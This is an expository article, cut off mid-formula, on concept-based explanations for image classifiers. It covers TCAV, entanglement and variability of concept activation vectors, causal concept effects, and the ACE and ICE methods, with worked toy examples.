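# Concept-based explanations in explainable AI: how the main methods work and whether they are faithful

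## What faithfulness asks of a concept-based explanation

Explainable AI is the field that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gave the output it did. Concept-based explanations, one family of methods in that field, explain a prediction using properties a person can recognise, such as stripes, wheels or a yellow belly, instead of the thousands of numbers inside the network. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed set, although researchers have also applied the same ideas to text and video. The main open question is whether these explanations are faithful, meaning whether their concepts reflect what the network computes or only what a person would expect it to compute.

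Heatmaps, also known as saliency maps, are a more familiar way to explain an image classifier. They mark the pixels that influenced a prediction most, but they don't show what about those pixels mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard network labelled "shovel". The heatmap marks part of the picture as influential but doesn't explain why that part led to the label. The paper's concept-based method found two concepts behind it: dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The training images probably didn't include astronauts' trousers. If this explanation of the mistake is true, somebody could act on it.

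Heatmaps can also mislead the people who read them. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures with captions written across them and separately determined whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty people then used heatmaps to judge which one a network relied on more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

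### Concepts as directions inside the network

Researchers use "concept" loosely. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), a concept can be a colour, an object or even an idea. Most methods look for concepts in the same place, partway through the network.

A network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces is its activation. Cutting the network after a given layer splits it into two parts, which Kumar and Ahuja (2025) call g and f in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. The first part, g, turns an input x into the activation g(x), and the second part, f, turns that activation into the output, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

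Take a toy network that tells zebras from horses and whose activation has only three numbers, where a real one has hundreds or more. For one photograph, g returns the activation (3, 1, 2). The second part gives each class a raw score, its logit. For "zebra" it doubles the first number, adds the second and subtracts the third:

zebra logit = 2 × 3 + 1 − 2 = 5

If the logit for "horse" is 3, the usual conversion to probabilities gives zebra about 88%.

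Most methods represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the vector that points that way is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the term, collect pictures that show the concept and random pictures for contrast, then fit the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The CAV points straight across the boundary, towards the pictures with the concept. Suppose the CAV for stripes in the toy network is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Two numbers then describe the part that stripes play:

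- The concept score is how strongly the concept is present in this photograph. Here it is how far the activation extends along the CAV: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6.
- The concept importance is how much the concept matters to an output. Here it is the rise in the zebra logit for one unit step along the CAV: 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 − 0 = 2.

A second concept, grass, has the CAV (0, 0, 1). Its score is 2 and its importance is −1, so grass counts against zebra. The explanation lists stripes as present and strongly in favour of zebra, and grass as present and mildly against it. Methods differ in how they compute the score and the importance, but their output usually looks something like this.

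### Understandable, faithful, transparent

Two lines about stripes and grass are easy to understand, but they may not be faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers had too often confused plausibility with faithfulness. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They were writing about language processing, but the distinction applies just as well to images.

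An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an invented example shows. A network learns to label photographs "ship" from a collection in which nearly every ship is at sea, and the only thing that raises its ship logit is a broad stretch of water. An analyst wants to know whether the network uses hulls, so she collects photographs of hulls, adds random photographs for contrast, and computes the CAV that separates them. Because the hulls in her photographs sit in water, the direction she finds is mostly the direction for water. A step along it raises the ship logit, so the resulting explanation is that hulls are very important. This is plausible because ships have hulls, but the network is responding to water, so it will miss a ship in dry dock and label a photograph of an empty bay "ship".

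The analyst could try to check her explanation by comparing its outputs with the network's. A rule that answers "ship" whenever there is a hull agrees with the network on almost all of her photographs. This agreement is called fidelity, and several formal measures of faithfulness build on it. But a rule and a network can give the same answers on the pictures tested and still reach them in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. That assumption is false in the ship case, but the comparison may not show this until someone tests a photograph of a ship in dry dock.

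The elements of the example occur in real models. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that the vision models it analysed relied largely on relevant concepts, but that a significant share of the explanations included spurious ones, such as water in images of ships. In a well-known case involving heatmaps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared heatmaps from a trained network with heatmaps from an untrained copy whose internal numbers were random. For some widely used methods, the two hardly differed, and the heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any access to the network. An outline of the main object looks like a sensible explanation, which is presumably why the problem had gone unnoticed.

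*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a more ambiguous case. One existing method explained the scene label "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, which are all natural choices. The researchers then fitted simple classifiers to a network's features to see how well each concept could be learned, and found all five harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on the idea that the network first finds a toilet and then infers a bathroom. The result is not conclusive, because toilet scored only slightly lower than bathroom (39.9 against 43.3 on their scale), and even an unreliable toilet detector might contribute something to the answer.

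None of these faults is visible in the explanation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where decisions carry legal weight. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through indirect proxies that rest on different assumptions, their conclusions vary across tasks and models, and validation remains an open problem.

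Transparency is a further property, the degree to which a person can follow each step from the input to the concepts and from the concepts to the output. In the toy network, the second step is simple arithmetic, but the explanation doesn't show how g turned pixels into a stripes score of 2.6. If f were itself a deep network, the list of concepts could stay the same and even be faithful, but the reader would have to take the step from "stripes" to "zebra" on trust. Kumar and Ahuja make the related point that when an explanation needs a complicated rule to turn concepts back into predictions, the difficulty of interpretation has only moved to that rule.

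### Why the lists are short

Most methods aim for a handful of concepts per explanation, usually because people's working memory, which holds information while they reason with it, is limited. The review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives the classic estimate of its capacity as seven chunks, plus or minus two, and the later revision as four, plus or minus one. A chunk is a group that memory handles as a single item, such as the letters IBM for most people. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, likewise put the limit at about three or four items or well-learned chunks. Grouping helps up to a point, but *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) notes that a new named chunk can shorten an explanation while giving the reader one more idea to process.

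These figures are not strict limits, because someone reading a list on a screen can look back at it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations directly with 125 people they recruited online. Participants saw a picture and a list of concepts, marked which concepts were present, and then chose which of four labels the model had predicted.

| Concepts in the explanation | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Median time per picture |
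|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

Participants could choose explanations of 4 to 64 concepts, and the longer ones matched the model more often. Still, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. They had little background in machine learning, and the researchers say a developer looking for a bug might accept a longer list. The short lists also helped only a little. People shown 8 concepts identified the model's prediction 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people shown only example pictures.

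Shortening a list of concepts reduces accuracy, as the toy network shows. Multiplying each score by its importance gives 2.6 × 2 for stripes and 2 × (−1) for grass, which add up to 3.2, but the network's logit was 5. The activation rebuilt from the two concepts alone, called the reconstruction, is (1.56, 2.08, 2). The rest of the original activation, called the residual, is (1.44, −1.08, 0). The second part of the network also uses the residual, which contributes the missing 1.8. A third, well-chosen concept would account for that 1.8 here. In a real network with hundreds of dimensions, eight or sixteen directions will generally leave a residual, which may or may not matter to the prediction.

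The same group measured a related trade-off a year later in *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023). They held the number of concepts at 16 and varied how the explanation expressed them. For explanations fitted to the full output of a network that sorts indoor from outdoor scenes, unrestricted numbers for each concept left an average gap of 0.93 between the explanation's output and the network's. Yes-or-no labels, which are easier to read, left a gap of 4.20. Probabilities, meant as the middle option, did worst at 6.79. Unrestricted numbers came closest in this task and in two others with more classes.

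If every readable explanation loses something, the question of whether an explanation is faithful has no useful yes-or-no answer. Jacovi and Goldberg reach this conclusion and call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They ask instead for measures of how faithful a method is, which might show that it is faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another.

### Two choices that sort the methods

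Poeta and colleagues classify concept-based methods by two distinctions, as do Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. The first is whether people supply the concepts or the method discovers them. The second is whether the concepts are introduced after training, which makes the method post-hoc, or are part of the model that makes the prediction.

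| | People name the concepts | The method discovers the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | TCAV tests how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures | ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders break activations down into recurring directions |
| Built in | Concept bottleneck models predict named concepts first, then the output from those predictions | FaCT makes its predictions through concepts that it has discovered |

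Named concepts have a known meaning, but someone has to label pictures for them, and the explanation can include only concepts in the vocabulary. The choice of labelled pictures can also change the explanation considerably. In a 2022 study, Ramaswamy and colleagues applied the same method to the same network using different collections of labelled pictures. One collection explained the network's "hockey arena" label with grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while another produced plaything and road. Discovered concepts come from the network's own activations, so they aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary. But they have no names, and a person has to guess from example pictures what each one stands for. Fel and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in this guessing, since the concepts that make sense to people are not necessarily the ones the model uses.

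Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy and can be applied to networks already in use. According to Poeta and colleagues, their main drawback is that they cannot guarantee that the model uses the concepts at all. Even when the concepts are built into the model and the prediction has to pass through them, Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify like any other. *FaCT* (2025) notes that concept bottleneck models and similar designs often give unfaithful explanations too, partly because a concept prediction can carry information beyond the concept it is named after.

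The distinction between post-hoc and built-in explanations is not always clear. A post-hoc concept bottleneck adds a layer of concepts to an already trained network, and the new model predicts through that layer. Kůr and colleagues class it as explainable by design, despite its name.

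## TCAV: testing for concepts that people have named

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, is the best-known post-hoc method for named concepts. It tests one concept and one class at a time, for example whether stripes matter when a network labels pictures "zebra", and produces a single number for the whole class. The concept can be anything that pictures can illustrate, even if the people who trained the network didn't have it in mind.

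### From example pictures to a score

The procedure has three steps:

1. The analyst chooses a layer and fits a linear classifier to the activations of concept pictures and random pictures there, which gives the CAV as described earlier. In one of the original experiments, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.
2. For each picture of the class in question, the analyst computes how fast the class logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV.
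3. The TCAV score is the share of those pictures for which the logit rises.

The rate of change in step 2 is a directional derivative. If fₖ is the part of the network that turns an activation into the logit of class k, and v is the CAV, then for a picture x

S(x) = ∇fₖ(g(x)) · v

The gradient ∇fₖ gives how much the logit rises per unit increase in each number in the activation. In the toy zebra network, the gradient is (2, 1, −1). The derivative is the concept importance calculated earlier, which was 2 for stripes.

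The toy network uses fixed weights after the chosen layer, so the derivative is 2 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1. In real networks, the derivative is also the same for every photograph at a layer followed only by a weighted sum. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) leaves out such layers because a single CAV's score there can only be 0 or 1. At earlier layers, the gradient differs between photographs. If the derivative is positive for 83 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.83.

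A score near 1 means that the concept usually favours the class, a score near 0 means that it usually counts against the class, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 adds as much as a derivative of 2. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the sizes, but they chose the share of positive derivatives because it is easy to read.

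Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, will produce a CAV, so a score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of random CAVs, which come from classifiers that separate one random set from another. They train 30 CAVs per concept and accept a result only if the difference has a p-value below 0.01. Both tests guard against chance results, but neither can detect a CAV that consistently represents something other than the concept it is named after.

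### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red mattered to "fire engine", stripes to "zebra" and Siberian huskies to "dogsled". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and arms mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The significance test removed dots, which had received a high score for "zebra" at one layer of GoogLeNet. Most of these results are what people would expect, which makes them plausible but is little evidence of faithfulness.

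The captioned pictures on which heatmaps misled people give better evidence, because the researchers could check separately what the networks used. The pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and each of four networks trained on a set with a different share of wrong captions. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where only a network that relied on the picture itself would stay accurate. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. However, the two concepts were unusually easy to separate, because the CAV for captions came from pictures in which the researchers had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

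They also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. For level 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores. For level 1, a kind of aneurysm that points to a more severe level also scored fairly high, and the network often graded level 1 as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. The explanation fits the mistakes, but nobody changed the sign in the images to see whether the grade changed.

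### When a CAV stands for more than its name

One result in the original paper already pointed to a problem. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, apparently because the CAV also reflected the suits that chief executives wear.

Researchers call this entanglement, and a small calculation shows how it can produce a false explanation. Suppose a new network has one direction for stripes and one for grass, at right angles and each of length 1. The analyst's pictures of stripes mostly show zebras on grassland, so her CAV is 0.8 of the stripes direction plus 0.6 of the grass direction. The zebra logit rises by 1 for each unit of grass and doesn't respond to stripes at all. The derivative along her CAV is

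0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

This is positive for every picture, so the TCAV score for "stripes" is 1. Repeating the test with new random pictures won't expose the error, because the grass is in the concept pictures, which stay the same. Having less grass doesn't help much either. A CAV with components of 0.995 for stripes and 0.1 for grass gives a derivative of 0.1, and the score is still 1.

A CAV can point in the wrong direction even when the example pictures are well balanced. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trace this to the classifier, which is trained to separate the two groups as well as possible. Suppose the first number in an activation is stripes plus brightness and the second is brightness alone. The best detector of stripes subtracts the second number from the first, so the CAV is (1, −1), but adding stripes to a picture moves the activation along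 (1, 0). A network whose output only rises as scenes get darker would then appear sensitive to stripes. They propose pattern-based CAVs, which model the concept's signal. The simplest version is the average activation of the pictures with the concept minus the average of those without it. In this example it gives (1, 0), provided that both groups are equally bright on average. It wouldn't fix the earlier example, because the two groups there differ in grass.

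Nicolson and colleagues tested for entanglement with Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures in which they control the colour, shape and texture of every object. In one version, every combination was equally common. In another, only triangles could be red. They trained a network on each version and measured which concepts mattered to the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't involve colour. In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. In the second, red did too. The second network also classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, so the researchers conclude that it probably didn't use red. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since red could add a little to the logit without ever changing the answer.

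They also found that colours could be negatively entangled. The CAV for red pointed partly away from blue and green, so it represented "red, and not blue or green".

TCAV's results also depend on the choice of layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, even though classifiers could detect the shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Layers split evenly in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively, but agreement was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14%, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

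Better CAVs would not remove this disagreement entirely. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a step along one layer's CAV can have the same effect as a fixed step at a later layer, for every input, only if the computation between the two layers is linear apart from a part that repeats with each such step. They think real networks are unlikely to have this form. When they searched directly for the best-matching vector in ResNet-50, some mismatch remained.

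The third property they tested was position. They built CAVs from pictures with stripes only on the left or only on the right, and applied them to the class "striped triangles on the left". The CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random CAVs. An analyst whose examples happen to show a concept on one side may therefore be testing something narrower than she thinks. She can also compare CAVs for different positions to check whether a network treats a concept the same way everywhere in the picture.

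To address these problems, they advise building CAVs at several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and mapping which regions of the picture contribute to each CAV. They tried these checks on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using 70 pictures per concept. When the contrast pictures were random, the classifiers behind the medical CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the random pictures with ones labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. The TCAV scores looked reassuring in both cases, with irregular features of a mole counting towards cancer, as a doctor would expect.

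Comparing the CAVs, however, showed a problem with the second kind of contrast. Concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often had CAVs that were more similar to each other than to any others, probably because they shared the same contrast pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. The checks revealed a problem with a plausible explanation that had passed the significance test, but they provided no way to fix it.

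### How much depends on the pictures

The melanoma case shows that the pictures without a concept can shape a CAV as much as the pictures with it. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) explain why this happens with pattern-based CAVs. The expected CAV is the mean activation of the concept pictures minus the mean activation of the others, so changing either mean changes the CAV. They call the choice of the other pictures "rather arbitrary". To show how far someone could exploit this freedom, they ran a worst-case attack on a small image classifier, manipulating a CAV at the level of activations to push the derivatives for chosen classes towards the sign they wanted.

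Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of example pictures matters when nobody deliberately manipulates it. They took 32 concepts that appear in two public collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, and used each collection to build a CAV for each concept in the same network. They compared the two CAVs for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was about 0.08. Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would also score close to 0, so the two CAVs for a concept such as "box" or "rock" were almost unrelated. Even so, both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well within their own collection.

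This may happen because the collections contain different things. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem with NetDissect, a method that names individual units of a network after the concept they respond to most. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names depending on the collection, including one that was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few suitable collections exist.

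Their second finding is that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they explain, and it isn't limited to the bathroom example. The median detection score, where 100% is perfect, was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the larger collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal. It was 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers commonly explain with those concepts. For a collection of bird pictures, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on them, while each concept had only a simple classifier on top of existing features. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

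They also recommend using fewer than 32 concepts per explanation, because people coped poorly with longer lists. Existing methods used as many as 1,197. Longer lists didn't help people predict the model's output either. Accuracy was 63.2% with 16 concepts and 63.6% with 32, slightly lower than with 8. TCAV tests concepts one at a time, so the analyst decides how many to report, but she can only report concepts she thought to test. Methods that discover concepts without labels, such as ICE, are designed to remove that limit.

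### Whether a second run gives the same score

Even when the concept pictures stay the same, the choice of random pictures can change the score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that the score for the same network and concept may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of the derivative for any one input shrinks at the same rate, so using ten times as many random pictures cuts both variances to a tenth. Experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models agreed with the theory.

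In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, because the score counts the signs of derivatives. If a concept has no effect on the logit for some picture, the true derivative is 0 and the estimate falls slightly above or below it. More random pictures bring the estimate closer to 0, but it is still as likely to be positive as negative. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting all the random pictures into one run to get a stable CAV, for instance to steer a network, but dividing them among several runs and averaging the results to get a stable TCAV score.

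Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the second piece of advice. Dividing the pictures makes each CAV noisier, they argue, and pulls the average score towards 0.5. They keep a single CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one:

Φ(α × S(x))

Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the derivative is 0. The number α sets how steeply it rises, and a very large α gives ordinary TCAV. If the noise is normally distributed, one choice of α gives the same average as the multi-run method with about a third less variance. Another choice of α makes the result for each picture the probability that the true derivative is positive. If the estimate is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, the picture contributes Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, whereas ordinary TCAV would count it as 1.

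The two groups disagree less than it seems, because averaging over runs does reduce the variance for anyone who keeps counting signs. In the smooth version, when the concept has no effect on a picture, the probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is a third of the coin toss's, but it doesn't shrink to zero however many pictures go into the CAV. Neither remedy fixes entanglement. With more pictures, the CAV made of stripes and grass becomes a more reliable estimate of a direction that mixes the two, not of the direction for stripes alone.

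### Sensitivity and causal effect

A deeper objection applies even to a clean and stable CAV. TCAV measures how the network's output responds to a small change in its internal activations. People who read that stripes matter to "zebra" usually take it to mean that the network would have classified the picture differently without the stripes. But the output can respond to the change in activations even when removing the stripes would not change the classification, and the reverse can also happen.

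Suppose a network adds 2 to the zebra logit for each unit of stripes, but only up to a stripes score of 2. A photograph with a score of 2.6 is past that limit, so the logit's derivative along the CAV is 0 and TCAV doesn't count the picture, even though removing the stripes would lower the logit by 4. TCAV can also make the opposite error and credit a concept the network doesn't use, if the CAV has picked up something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the grass.

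Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, propose measuring the change in the picture itself. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, is one of the four authors. They define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f(I) as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over pictures I. The "do" comes from causal inference and means that someone sets the concept to present or absent and changes nothing else. Without it, the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that don't, and these may differ in many other ways.

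Their simplest test used pictures of a single bar, which a network had to label horizontal or vertical. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network nevertheless learned to ignore colour and gave the same answer when the researchers recoloured a bar, so the causal effect was 0. The TCAV score for colour was 1.0. Further tests varied how closely the concept went with the class, both for bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in:

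| Pictures | Share with the concept in each class | True causal effect | Estimate from generated pictures | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

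The TCAV scores in the last column are on a different scale from the causal effects, although Goyal and colleagues read them as overestimates. A TCAV score is a share of pictures, with 0.5 as its neutral point, whereas the causal effect is a difference in the classifier's output. Part of the gap may also arise because a very confident network's logit can shift without visibly changing its output. The first row is still evidence against reading a high TCAV score as a sign that the concept makes a difference, and so are the second and third rows, where the same score goes with two different effects.

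Removing a zebra's stripes from a photograph is much harder than recolouring a bar, so Goyal and colleagues train a generator, a network that draws pictures from a class label, a concept label and a random code. They draw each picture twice, changing only the concept label, then run both versions through the classifier and average the difference in its output. The resulting estimates, shown in the table, are close to the true effects. A variant that starts from a real picture does worse, estimating 0.04 where the true effect is 0.39.

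The generator can reintroduce the original confusion. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in its training pictures, it may draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, which is false for concepts that exclude each other. For ordinary photographs, the true effect is usually unknown, so there is nothing to compare the estimate with. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how much blonde hair affects a classifier that labels faces as male or female, they could only check the result against pictures from another generator.

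The causal effect also addresses a narrower question than the one TCAV was designed to address. Anyone can compute it without the activations, so it can show that a concept changes the output without revealing how the network represents that concept.

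## ICE: discovered concepts that map back to the prediction

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) so that users would not have to choose the concepts themselves, as they do with TCAV. ACE groups similar-looking image patches and treats each group as a concept. It outputs a ranked list of patches, but users can't work out the network's prediction from this list. Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), introduced a year later, addresses this by breaking activations down into concepts with a calculation that can also be run in reverse. An analyst can therefore rebuild the prediction from the concepts alone and see how far it is from the real one.

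### ACE: concepts from clustered segments

ACE starts with a trained classifier and a set of pictures from one class. In the main experiment, the classifier was Inception V3 and the pictures were 50 from each of 100 ImageNet classes. The method has three steps:

1. A segmentation program splits every picture into patches at three resolutions, giving 15, 50 and 80 segments. Small segments tend to capture textures, and larger ones capture parts or whole objects.
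2. ACE resizes each segment to fit the network's input and runs it through the network on its own. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the resulting activations into 25 groups around 25 centres. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre and discards the rest, along with any group whose segments come from only a few pictures.
3. Each surviving group supplies the example pictures for a CAV, and the TCAV score ranks the groups by importance.

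Fifty pictures cut into 145 segments each make 7,250 segments, of which at most 1,000 survive the second step.

Some of the rankings were what people would expect. For "police van", the lettering on the vehicle mattered and the asphalt under it didn't. Few people would have guessed that the players' jerseys would rank above the ball for "basketball", but that ranking may well be right about the network, because the researchers found jerseys in 48 of the 50 basketball training pictures they checked.

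Ghorbani and colleagues also checked whether the groups made sense to people. Around 30 participants picked the odd one out among six image segments, and were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. They agreed less about what to call the concepts, and on average 56% of them described a concept with the most common word or a synonym of it.

The researchers also ran two tests on the network itself. On 1,000 new pictures, the network kept about 80% of its original accuracy when it was shown only the five most important concepts, and removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. The researchers then pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network gave more than 80% of these collages the right label, for example labelling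 pieces of zebra skin "zebra". These results are better evidence of faithfulness than a sensible-looking list of concepts, but the network saw nothing like a collage in training, so its response to one may not reveal much about how it handles ordinary photographs.

Ghorbani and colleagues report that their method, ACE, produced a few incoherent groups, though none were among a class's five most important. Other groups looked like duplicates. For example, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. The researchers couldn't tell whether the network represents the three differently or the clustering had split one concept.

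### Why ACE doesn't run in reverse

If ACE explains "police van" with tyres and lettering, we can't calculate the logit the network would give from those two concepts alone. That would require an activation for the whole image. ACE has only the activations of separate patches, each computed as if the patch were a complete image, and it has no rule for combining them. The TCAV scores can't be added up to a logit either, because each is a proportion of images.

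*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ICE, identifies two ways ACE loses information. ACE discards some segments, and it ignores how far each remaining segment is from the centre of its group, treating all members as equally good examples. Because ACE's concepts can't be mapped back to the prediction, nobody can measure how much these losses matter.

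Clustering can be inverted if it uses a picture's own activations instead of cut-out patches. Kůr and colleagues describe ACE in this idealised form, where one concept score is 1 and the rest are 0. The reconstruction is then the centre of the nearest cluster. This is a crude approximation, because a region showing both fur and grass has to count as one or the other.

### Splitting activations into parts that add up

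ICE gets its patches from inside the network, so it doesn't need to cut up the picture. Near the end of a convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier at the time, the activation is still laid out as a grid whose positions roughly match regions of the picture. In ResNet-50, the grid has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, so one picture supplies 49 activations, each describing a region.

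The analyst collects pictures of one class and stacks all these activations into a table V, with one row per position. A hundred pictures give 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns. ICE then writes the table as

V = SP + U

- P has one row per concept. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, so it serves as a CAV.
- S has one row per position and one column per concept. It holds the concept scores.
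- U is the residual, whatever the concepts leave out.

ICE looks for the S and P that minimise the sum of the squared entries of U, with no negative numbers allowed in S or P. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Zhang and colleagues credit *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) with applying NMF to a network's activations before they did. For a new picture, ICE keeps P fixed and fits only the scores.

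The ban on negative numbers suits these networks because their layers commonly replace negative values with zero, so V has none. The ban also favours concepts that correspond to parts of an object, because concepts can add to one another but not cancel out.

Principal component analysis (PCA), an older way of compressing a table of numbers, has no such restriction. It finds the directions, at right angles to each other, along which the data vary most. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with activations that contain only "mouth" and "eyes". One of PCA's directions points towards negative values, which correspond to nothing in the picture. Clustering may return two groups that lie in the same direction and differ only in strength, while NMF can find the mouth direction and the eyes direction. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic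 Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that PCA may also miss a feature that appears in every picture of a class, such as a dog's head, because it adds nothing to the variation between pictures.

Fel and colleagues compared the three techniques on several networks. These are their results for ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes:

| Technique | Reconstruction error | Share of concept scores equal to zero | Change in concepts between subsets of the pictures |
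|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

Lower is better in the second and fourth columns. A standard theorem guarantees that PCA has the smallest error, but its concepts changed most when the researchers used different pictures of the same class. NMF's error was close to PCA's, and its concepts changed much less. Many zeros make an explanation shorter, because concepts that score zero can be left out.

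ICE illustrates a concept with the pictures that have the highest average score for it. In each picture, it highlights the positions where the score is above half of its range. As with ACE, the viewer has to name the concept.

### From concept scores to a logit

ICE works best at the last grid, where the rest of the network is very simple. ResNet-50 averages the activations over all 49 positions and takes a weighted sum for each class. If W holds the weights of one class and b is a constant that the network adds, then

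logit = mean(V) W + b = mean(S) PW + mean(U) W + b

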